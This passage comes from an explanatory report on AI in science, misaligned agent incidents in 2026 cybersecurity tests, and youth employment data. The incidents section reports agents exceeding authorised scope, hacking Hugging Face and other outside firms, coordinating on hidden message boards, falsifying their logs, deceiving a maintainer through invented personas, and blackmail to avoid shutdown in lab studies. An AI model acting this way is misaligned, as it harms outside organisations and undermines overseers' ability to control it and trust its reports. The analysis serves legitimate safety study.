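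Scientists in the survey also reported a tilt towards safer questions, which is harder to reconcile with Amodei's view. He expects most of the progress to come from a few unusual discoveries, many of which looked unpromising at first. A tool that helps people finish routine projects could draw effort away from the unusual ones. He would presumably answer that powerful AI could pursue both, but the survey describes how people use current tools.

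Automated laboratories could shorten the queue. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford University who has built fully virtual laboratories, told Hall that physical ones can still handle only limited kinds of experiment, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate, and the equipment can be prohibitively expensive.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study of academic scientists who use ChatGPT, found that 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. All three researchers work for OpenAI, and scientists who enrol in a ChatGPT plan are more likely than others to believe in it. The study also found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's requests, so most of the help so far goes to desk work.

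### Whether the benefits need autonomous agents

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and its creators won a Nobel Prize for it. It cannot send an email, write a computer virus or copy itself to another machine. If tools like this could deliver most of the medical benefits, society could get those benefits without the general, autonomous systems that prompt the most serious warnings about loss of control.

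Amodei argues that to transform biology, AI has to act as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, directs laboratory robots or human assistants, and invents new methods. He regards AlphaFold as proof that AI can beat decades of human effort, but also as "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". Jonah Cool, who works on life sciences at Anthropic, made the same distinction to Fortune (2026), saying the company wants AI to work with research teams across the whole scientific process.

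The drug example gives this view some support, since a tool that speeds up only discovery saves at most a sixth of the time. Specialised tools also need suitable data. AlphaFold learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had built over decades, and no comparable archive exists for many medical questions.

Scientists currently use specialised AI models and general language models for different work. Codreanu and colleagues counted more than 2,600 specialised models and found that the surveyed scientists used such models about as much as coding assistants. The specialised models made predictions and generated data within one field, while general models helped with coding, analysis and manuscripts. These uses overlapped little, so scientists would lose much of the help they now get if they gave up general models.

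A general model need not be autonomous, however, and the risks differ accordingly.

| Kind of system | Example | What it has contributed | Main security concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialised tool | AlphaFold | Predictions of protein shapes | Misuse, if a tool can help design something harmful |
| General model that a person directs | ChatGPT in an academic's office | Reading, writing, coding and analysis | Misuse, since it can explain dangerous methods |
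| General agents working mostly alone | Claude's search of the DNA database | Leads for laboratories to test | Misuse, plus harm that the agents cause on their own |

Using specialised AI tools reduces the risk of losing control of AI more than it reduces the risk of misuse. For example, a person who wants to make a toxin may find a protein-design tool more useful than a chatbot.

The benefit of autonomy is harder to judge. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, general Claude models designed proteins to attach to 15 chosen targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. Overall, more than 20 per cent of the designs worked, but the success rate ranged from 90 per cent for some targets to zero for others. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs, that Claude succeeded on 14 of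 the 15 targets, and that Anthropic chose not to use its most capable model. General agents can therefore do valuable specialised work without being the most powerful available. Anthropic also expected better results if expert designers guided the models, which suggests that supervision can improve this kind of research as well as make it safer.

Supervision also delays work less in biology than in most other fields, because the experiments are slow. If an experiment takes six weeks and a scientist spends a day reviewing the agent's plan first, the review adds about 2 per cent to the time. For an agent that writes software and tests it in ten minutes, a day's review would take up nearly all the time, and a company in a hurry would be tempted to drop it. The pressure to let agents work alone is therefore strongest in software and AI research, where a misaligned system could also do the most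 to escape control.

This argument weakens as laboratories become faster, and it doesn't cover searches too large for people to follow. No scientist could have approved each of the agents' choices among 200,000 enzymes. But the agents needed only a DNA database and computing power for that search, not the ability to order materials or use the open internet, and a scientist could read all 20 final reports before anyone began an experiment.

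## What incidents and tests show about misaligned behaviour

How closely people need to supervise AI agents depends partly on whether agents already act against their operators' intentions. Until the summer of 2026, evidence that they do came mostly from staged experiments. Then OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, each found that agents in their cybersecurity tests had attacked real organisations. People mostly agree on the facts but disagree about the cause, and therefore about what to expect from agents that nobody has told to hack anything.

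### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July 2026 OpenAI began a run of ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into software through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. It ran them without the filters that normally block hacking, to measure what the models could do. It intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

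Many of the tasks (30 to 40 per cent, according to the test's developers) were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another.

Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and on 8 July some found that they could leave each other messages in a shared internal software store. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research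 model, and the rest were copies of the publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that someone had left exposed online. A day later, agents were running their own code on the company's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines and had obtained some private data. Many of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. Agents then attacked OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of one cluster before a security alert on 19 July led staff to begin shutting down the tests.

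Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI said its agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company replaced the affected credentials, tightened its defences and reported the matter to law enforcement. OpenAI locked away the research model and later paused some of its training.

### What the agents were trying to do

Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They did not submit the flags because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. The attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it, so an agent could have passed by submitting the flag alone.

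METR studied 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer. This seemed to be the main motive for about 60 agents, while about 30 others seemed mainly interested in finding solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for answers. The two motives are hard to tell apart because an agent might read another agent's record for either purpose, and both are forms of reward hacking.

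The agents often recognised that they were exceeding their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote in its reasoning. Another noted that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Some agents refused to take part. One vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this manipulation of a real person. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in. In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted one.

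This undercuts the suggestion Fortune (2026) made in July that the models might not have considered their work cheating. The same article quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", and that claim is better supported. One agent that could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines held off on ethical grounds, though it kept using stolen credentials.

At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent falsified them in small trials. Their stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people. This is less sinister than plotting against staff, but a falsified record still misleads any engineer who later relies on it.

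Agents didn't always act to raise their own scores. Near the end of their budgets, agents ran experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the results. OpenAI suspects that the unauthorised communication came from training agents to work in teams. It also found that training had reinforced cheating by probing the test's infrastructure, which had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model.

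METR's findings on motive are less certain than its counts of agents and messages. OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions with METR in advance, and could remove non-public information from the report. Three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but said it might have missed some.

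Ordinary precautions would have helped a great deal. An OpenAI team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the people handling a related security incident in July did not understand its significance. OpenAI says its current monitors, which read models' reasoning, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the break-in. In a later test, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That result should be more reassuring to ChatGPT's users than to people worried about unreleased models inside a laboratory.

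### Anthropic's incidents, AISI's test and Kimi K3

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases found among about 141,000 test runs, and a wider search later found a fourth. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the connection open, so the agents did not have to break out of the test environment to get online.

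In one of the four cases, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. It recognised that the company was real but assumed the company was part of the exercise. In another, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In a third, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried to abandon its task and could not.

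In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code library used by programmers worldwide. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Early on, it had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It later convinced itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

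AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so they could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

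Anthropic says that in its own four incidents, Claude never hid its actions or tried to coordinate with other agents. In AISI's test, however, one agent tried to hide what it had done, and another left public offers of help that later agents found and used.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, did much less. During a test by the firm Frontier Security, it reached the internet and copied the answers from a public website, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* notes that it hacked no third party. The article also notes that anyone can obtain Kimi K3, whereas the other developers were testing unreleased models or had lowered the safeguards.

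| Case | Internet access | What the agents had been told | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blocked, but agents broke through | Use only the specified flaw | Break-ins at Hugging Face, at a customer of another cloud company and at OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Left open by mistake | There is no internet access | Unauthorised access to several outside organisations |
| AISI | Open on purpose | Nothing about what was forbidden online | Attempts to deceive real people, which failed |
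| Kimi K3 | Reached through a gap in the test environment | Solve the task | The model copied the answers and attacked nobody |

The incidents seem unlikely to have been a stunt to show off powerful products, though the law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators wondered whether they were. The victim of the break-in had already reported it to law enforcement, and AISI has no model to sell.

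### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This was reasonable on its face, because a model that attacks a real company while sincerely believing it is in a simulation is mistaken rather than misaligned. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Representative Casar objected that Mythos 5 had reached the correct conclusion and then reasoned itself out of it.

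By September Anthropic largely agreed with that criticism. To test how sincere the belief was, it had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

Anthropic then replayed the incident from just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the software, changing the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative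 in 22 per cent of replays.

Changing the model's belief that it was in a simulation mostly didn't change its behaviour, which suggests that the talk of simulation was at least partly an excuse. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and names recklessness as the second fault. The replays have weaknesses, since they began with a record of earlier misconduct that may have encouraged more, and AI graders judged the results. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was deliberately lying.

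In July, Anthropic was cautiously optimistic because the internal research model had stopped on its own. When the company replayed that moment many times, the model stopped in only about 5 per cent of replays, which weakened the case for optimism.

### Blackmail and cheating in the laboratory

In controlled experiments, researchers can vary one thing at a time, which they cannot do with accidents. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the job of managing email at a fictional company. Each model read emails showing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. Nobody told the models to protect themselves, but Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.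 When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, the blackmail almost disappeared. Telling the models not to do such things reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

Anthropic's second experiment, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, 2025), examined how such behaviour might arise. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write a program to detect cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time.

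Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 per cent, although the model still cheated. A plausible explanation is that a model with permission to cheat learns only that specific behaviour, rather than learning to break rules in general.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a larger follow-up, in which the company trained a model on 80 of its own training tasks that allowed cheating, then put it through simulations based on the summer's incidents. In a simplified copy of the Hugging Face case, the model attacked the simulated company in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary Claude models did. This is the best evidence so far that rewarding cheating can cause that kind of attack. It does not prove that rewarding cheating caused the real attack, which involved a different developer's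 model and hundreds of agents urging each other on.

### Are the experiments too contrived?

In the blackmail study, researchers gave the model a secret, a deadline and few other ways to pursue its goal. A critic can fairly say that they built a scenario in which blackmail was the only likely outcome. Anthropic acknowledged that the set-up was artificial, and it knew of no such blackmail in real use. The 96 per cent figure measures how models respond to that scenario, so it cannot be used to estimate how often an office assistant will blackmail anyone.

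Defenders of the tests reply that engineers also test bridges under loads that seldom occur. When millions of people use a system, even a rare situation is likely to arise somewhere. The summer's incidents strengthen this reply because nobody designed them to provoke misconduct. AISI was trying to compare two hacking exercises, during which invented identities and an attempt to deceive a stranger occurred.

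A subtler form of the objection is that models misbehave because they recognise that a test is not real. The evidence conflicts. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 per cent of runs where it wrote that the situation was a test. In Anthropic's 2026 simulations of a hacking exercise, newer models did severe harm only when they wrote that the environment was fake. So researchers can't simply discount either bad or good behaviour in tests. After the Mythos 5 case, a model's statement that it thought everything was simulated is a poor excuse for its behaviour.

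### Three readings of the incidents

The incidents could reflect wrong goals learned in training, careless instructions, or the special nature of hacking tests. These explanations make different predictions.

| Reading | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training taught the agents a wrong goal, such as passing tests by any route | Similar behaviour in ordinary work, even under clear limits, and more of it after training that rewards cheating |
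| The instructions were badly specified | Clear limits and solvable tasks should end the behaviour |
| Agents told to hack went too far | The behaviour should stay within hacking tasks |

Poor instructions explain much of the misbehaviour. Anthropic never specified which systems were in scope, and AISI did not tell its agents what they must not do online. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 case with hints that nobody had authorised the attack, the model carried it out much less often. But the ExploitGym agents knew the restrictions on them and discussed at length how to get round them, and some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic also found that reminding Mythos 5 of the limits made it stop at once in 90 per cent of replays if the reminder came immediately before the decision, but in only 40 per cent if it came three steps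 earlier. Such a reminder would therefore offer little protection over a run of nearly 2,000 steps.

Some evidence also suggests that hacking tests are a special case. All the known attacks on outsiders in these incidents happened during such tests, with safeguards off. Anthropic searched about 481 million records, including many from other kinds of work, and found no further case as severe. But milder versions occur in other kinds of work. In simulated programming and data jobs that an agent could not finish within its limits, Mythos 5 tried to exceed them in 59 per cent of runs and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent. OpenAI found that an agent asked to recreate a piece of software had instead broken into the testing system and copied the original.

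Learned goals remain part of the explanation, but the evidence fits a modest version in which agents have learned to pass tests by almost any route. It does not show that they want power for its own sake, and Anthropic found no sign in its cases of any aim beyond the assigned task. The explanations are also compatible. An impossible task gave the agents a reason to look for another way, their hacking skill made one possible, and what they had learned in training affected how far they went.

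The damage to Hugging Face was the same whatever the motive. The incident supports much of the argument that misaligned AI threatens security, because it shows that agents can pursue an unintended objective, acquire access that nobody gave them and harm an outside organisation. It doesn't support the last part, in which people cannot regain control. Hugging Face and OpenAI both regained control, although OpenAI took 11 days to notice the agents that had rebuilt the message board.

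### METR's verdict on the present risk

Anthropic claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR reviewed that claim in October, in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training good behaviour.

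METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also came to think, from examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that models are safe because their abilities are limited gets weaker as models become more capable. Better behaviour could make up for that, and there are some signs of improvement. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In the programming and data jobs, Mythos 5.1 never tried to cross the boundary. But a third is still a high rate, even in a test designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic's testing before release had not revealed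 the problem with Mythos 5. AISI reported in December 2026 that leading models are also becoming harder to oversee.

### What would settle the dispute

The most useful experiment would train two copies of a model, one on the usual tasks and one on the same tasks after outsiders had removed every task that rewards cheating. Researchers would then give both copies long jobs with clear limits and a safe way to give up. Only some of the jobs would involve hacking. If clear limits ended the misconduct in both copies, bad instructions would be the main cause. If it persisted only in the hacking jobs, that would support the view that hacking is a special case. If it persisted in ordinary work but only in the copy with the usual training, that training would be the cause. Anthropic's model trained on 80 flawed tasks is a step towards this experiment, but it tested the effect of adding a lot of cheating,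 so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer removed the last of it.

Such tests would have to be large and include groups of agents. Suppose one agent in 10,000 would set up a forbidden message board. A test of 300 agents working alone would have a 97 per cent chance of missing this behaviour, while a launch of 50,000 would produce about five such agents. Others might then join them, as most of the agents on OpenAI's message board did. A developer could therefore find nothing wrong when it tests agents one at a time and still have a serious problem when it runs them together.

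Outsiders also need to see how the models were trained. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether specific training runs reinforced the misconduct, whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR's investigation at OpenAI covered none of these questions. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR an initial eight weeks of access to its staff and to records from outside the period of its incidents.

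## What employment data show so far

Most studies find no sign so far of job losses from AI across the whole economy. Economists disagree about whether AI has made it harder for young people to start a career in occupations such as programming and customer service. The evidence is less direct than the records of the Hugging Face break-in, because economists have to infer AI's effect from payrolls, surveys and government records. That is difficult because many other things changed around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

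### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence is in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They first published the study in August 2025 and revised it a year later with records up to June 2026. The records come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers, and cover between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms. The economists ranked occupations by exposure to language models and divided them into fifths.

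Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the records show no general displacement. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths, while it grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the less exposed ones. Older workers had no comparable gap. In the two most exposed fifths, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10 per cent.

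The 19 per cent shortfall compares young people's employment in exposed jobs with their employment in less exposed jobs, so it is not the share who lost their jobs. For example, the firms might employ 100 young people, 57 of them in exposed jobs, the same proportion as in 2022. If six of the 57 took less exposed jobs instead, exposed employment would fall by 10.5 per cent and other employment would grow by 14 per cent. The shortfall would be more than 21 per cent, although all 100 people would still have work. In the real records, the total number of young workers fell by about 2 per cent while total employment grew by 6 per cent, so young people fell behind by about 7 per cent overall.

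The shortfall was 15 per cent in the data to July 2025, so it widened by four percentage points in 11 months. At that pace it would reach about 36 per cent by May 2030, the end of the period in which Amodei said AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make no such projection, and a linear projection is unreliable when the technology is changing this quickly.

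### Fewer hires, mostly where AI automates

Employers reduced the number of young workers in jobs exposed to AI mainly by hiring fewer of them. After 2022 young workers became less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. People who already had jobs were therefore fairly safe, but those looking for a first job found fewer openings. Base pay followed similar trends in exposed and other jobs, though the records exclude bonuses and shares.

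Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on what people ask Claude to do, which separate requests that hand over a task (automating use) from those that help a person do it (complementary use). Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's automating use. The link was weaker for workers in their late twenties and close to zero for those over 40. Complementary use had no clear link with young people's employment and a small positive one for workers over 40.

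This is the study's strongest reason to suspect AI, because there is no obvious reason why higher interest rates would hurt young people mainly in the jobs that Claude's users automate. The decline was also sharpest in the states where people use Claude most, although those states may differ in other ways, such as how many technology firms they have.

The economists suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and manuals, more easily than judgement gained through experience. New graduates have plenty of codified knowledge but little of this judgement. However, the link between codified knowledge and weak hiring is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for how many graduates each occupation employs.

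### Education and the pandemic

To test other explanations, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, then adjusted for differences between them.

| Adjustment | Young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points lower |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points lower |
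| Amount of remote work | 15 points lower |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | 9 points lower |
| All three | 8 points lower, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for education changes the estimate the most, but how to interpret that change is disputable. If the pandemic left recent graduates with weaker skills, employers might have hired fewer of them even without AI, and the smaller estimate of 9 points is closer to the truth. But if AI replaces exactly the knowledge that a degree provides, adjusting for education removes part of the effect that the economists want to measure. They therefore treat 9 and 18 points as the two ends of a range. The payroll data alone can't narrow that range much, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 per cent graduates.

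Some of the decline also predates ChatGPT. Exposed jobs for young people had gained about 13 points on less exposed jobs by mid-2020, during the pandemic, when office workers could stay at home. They have since lost about 30 points. The first 13 points of the decline reversed the pandemic gain by about November 2022. The other 17 came later, after a return to normal should have ended.

Estimates of when AI could have begun to affect employment depend on the method. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), by the same economists, compares exposed and less exposed workers within each firm, which removes the effect of a bad year for the firm as a whole. With this method, the decline becomes noticeable only in 2024. That timing fits an AI explanation better than an immediate drop would, since few employers could have reorganised around ChatGPT within weeks. However, the economists say in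 *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) that their within-firm estimates have become more sensitive to statistical choices since they improved their data processing.

National surveys show a much weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was about 13 points in the ADP records but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health care and public administration. ADP's clients in the study are larger than average, so some young people may have moved to new or small firms that the records miss. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may also explain part of the difference.

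### Interest rates and a weak market for new hires

Employers might have cut recruitment because of interest rates alone. American rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, which made it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand. But the jobs most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to be the least exposed to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked. This evidence helps, but the measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work.

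*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, provides a separate check using government records that link employers to their workers. In the most exposed fifth of industries within each state, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 per cent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it stayed stable in other industries. A fall in hiring was again the main cause, and it appeared across most sectors. Tucker estimated that interest-rate shocks could account for up to a quarter of the relative decline, or about 3 of the 12 points.

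Tucker found that hiring dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out, before most firms had used the technology. Employers may have stopped recruiting because they expected AI to do the work later, but the drop could also have another cause. Tucker found some signs that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic. The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only relative to a smaller workforce. An employer with 100 young workers that hires 40 a year has the same hiring rate as one with 80 that hires 32.

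In its *Class of 2026* series, the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, doubts that AI has caused the rise in youth unemployment. Unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, even though graduates are more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Elsewhere in the series, the institute blames a low rate of hiring throughout the economy. When firms neither hire nor fire, people without a job suffer most, and many of them are young.

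A general hiring slump helps explain why young people are struggling, but it is a weaker explanation for why jobs exposed to AI are doing worst. The comparison with non-graduates doesn't rule out AI as a cause either, because many exposed jobs, such as bank teller or receptionist, don't require a degree. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed ones lost young workers.

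### The same pattern in earlier recessions

The size of the gap alone would be weak evidence about AI's effect if a similar gap had opened before language models existed. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) checks for an earlier gap by applying today's exposure scores to government records from the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and comparing people aged 22 to 24 with people aged 35 to 44. The table converts the results to percentages.

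| Change in employment | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period, to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young workers, most exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Young workers, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Older workers, most exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Older workers, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra shortfall for young workers in exposed industries | 15% | 18% | 16% |

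Exposed industries fell further behind other industries for young workers than for older ones, and the last row shows how much further. The difference is almost the same in all three periods, although AI could not have caused it in the first two. Employers in these industries evidently hire fewer young workers when business is bad for any reason.

The rest of the table gives some support to the suspicion that AI is responsible. In both earlier periods, older workers lost jobs in exposed industries too. This time their employment there rose slightly, although the estimate is imprecise, and employment elsewhere grew for both age groups. The recent gap is also larger than nearly all the gaps Meng and Chen found in periods without a recession, which suggests that something unusual has happened to young workers. But when Meng and Chen randomly shuffled the exposure scores among industries in the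 same broad sector, about 12 per cent of the shuffles produced a gap at least as large. The change may therefore have affected whole sectors rather than the most exposed industries within them.

They also examined the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate, up to September 2026. They found almost no gap from November 2022 to June 2025, but a gap of about 12 per cent from July 2025, because the number of young people in exposed jobs stayed flat while other groups grew. This timing would fit the spread of more capable AI agents. But when they used a second method, which gives small and large occupations the same weight, the gap fell to about 2 per cent, too small to distinguish from chance.

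### Employers that use AI and those that don't

These studies all infer AI's effect from the kind of job a person does. A more direct approach is to find out which employers use AI and compare their workers with those at other employers. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did this for Denmark in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linking a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, software developers and office clerks.

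Workers who used chatbots had the same average pay and hours as similar workers who did not, and the results rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent in either direction. Denmark had also seen a decline in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI. But workplaces that encouraged AI use neither hired fewer young workers nor lost more of them than other workplaces. If AI were replacing young staff directly, the decline should have been larger at the workplaces that encouraged its use.

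The work itself changed. About 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time saved on other tasks. In workplaces that promoted AI, about 17 per cent of users had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking its output, which fits the reinstatement effect in Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model. A few adopters also moved into better-paid occupations.

This is the strongest evidence against the claim that AI was already displacing young workers by 2024. But the records end in December 2024 and concern chatbots, so they don't cover the agents that can now complete long tasks alone. Comparing adopters with other employers also can't detect any effect that reaches both. For example, an accountancy firm that has never bought AI may still hire fewer juniors because its clients now use ChatGPT to answer simple tax questions, or because its partners expect to need fewer juniors soon.

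Norway is another early test case because 35 per cent of its workers used generative AI at work in 2025, compared with a European Union average of 15 per cent. Researchers there compared people aged 22 to 25 in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, before and after ChatGPT's release, and found no displacement so far, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026).

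### What findings of no effect can rule out

The Budget Lab at Yale University, which regularly tracks AI and jobs, found no clear link between AI use and employment in its analysis of 14 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). The data may be too imprecise to detect an effect, so this result does not show that AI has had none.

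Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, calculated how large an effect could go undetected. They began with surveys in which American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3 per cent of their working hours and saving 1.4 to 2.2 per cent of their total working hours. Over the period relevant to the Budget Lab comparison, each hour of AI use saved about 22 minutes.

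They then imagined that employers turned every saved hour into job cuts, which they call full conversion. In a country with 100 million workers, a saving of 2.2 per cent would remove 2.2 million jobs. Their model expresses the effect on each occupation as:

fall in employment ≈ *q* × share of work time done with AI

The value *q* is how strongly employment responds to AI use, and it is 0.36 under full conversion. If workers in a clerical occupation spend 10 per cent of their time using AI, full conversion would cut their employment by about 3.6 per cent.

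Meng and Chen next repeated the Budget Lab comparison with data from the Current Population Survey. Employment had grown about 1.3 per cent more in exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a relative fall of 5 per cent to a rise of 7.6 per cent. The bottom of that interval corresponds to a *q* of 0.39. Full conversion, at a *q* of 0.36, would have produced a relative fall of roughly 4.6 per cent, just inside the interval. So employers could have turned all the reported savings into job cuts with no clear effect in the survey data. A second comparison, based on earlier work by Chandar, gave an upper bound of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

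This doesn't mean such cuts took place. The best estimate was a small relative gain in exposed jobs, and the Danish workers mostly filled the time they saved with other work. Meng and Chen roughly calculate that if any Danish job losses fell only on young workers, employers turned at most about a third of the saved time into job cuts, or slightly over two fifths under other assumptions. Evidence on which workplaces use AI can therefore rule out much more than exposure scores can.

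The American data also come close to excluding full conversion, and would do so if AI use were just over 10 per cent more concentrated in exposed jobs than Meng and Chen assumed. They made several of their choices after seeing the results, and they assumed that employment responds to AI in the same way in every occupation. Reported time savings may also understate AI's effect, because when an employer uses an agent for a whole job instead of hiring someone, there is no worker to report the time saved.

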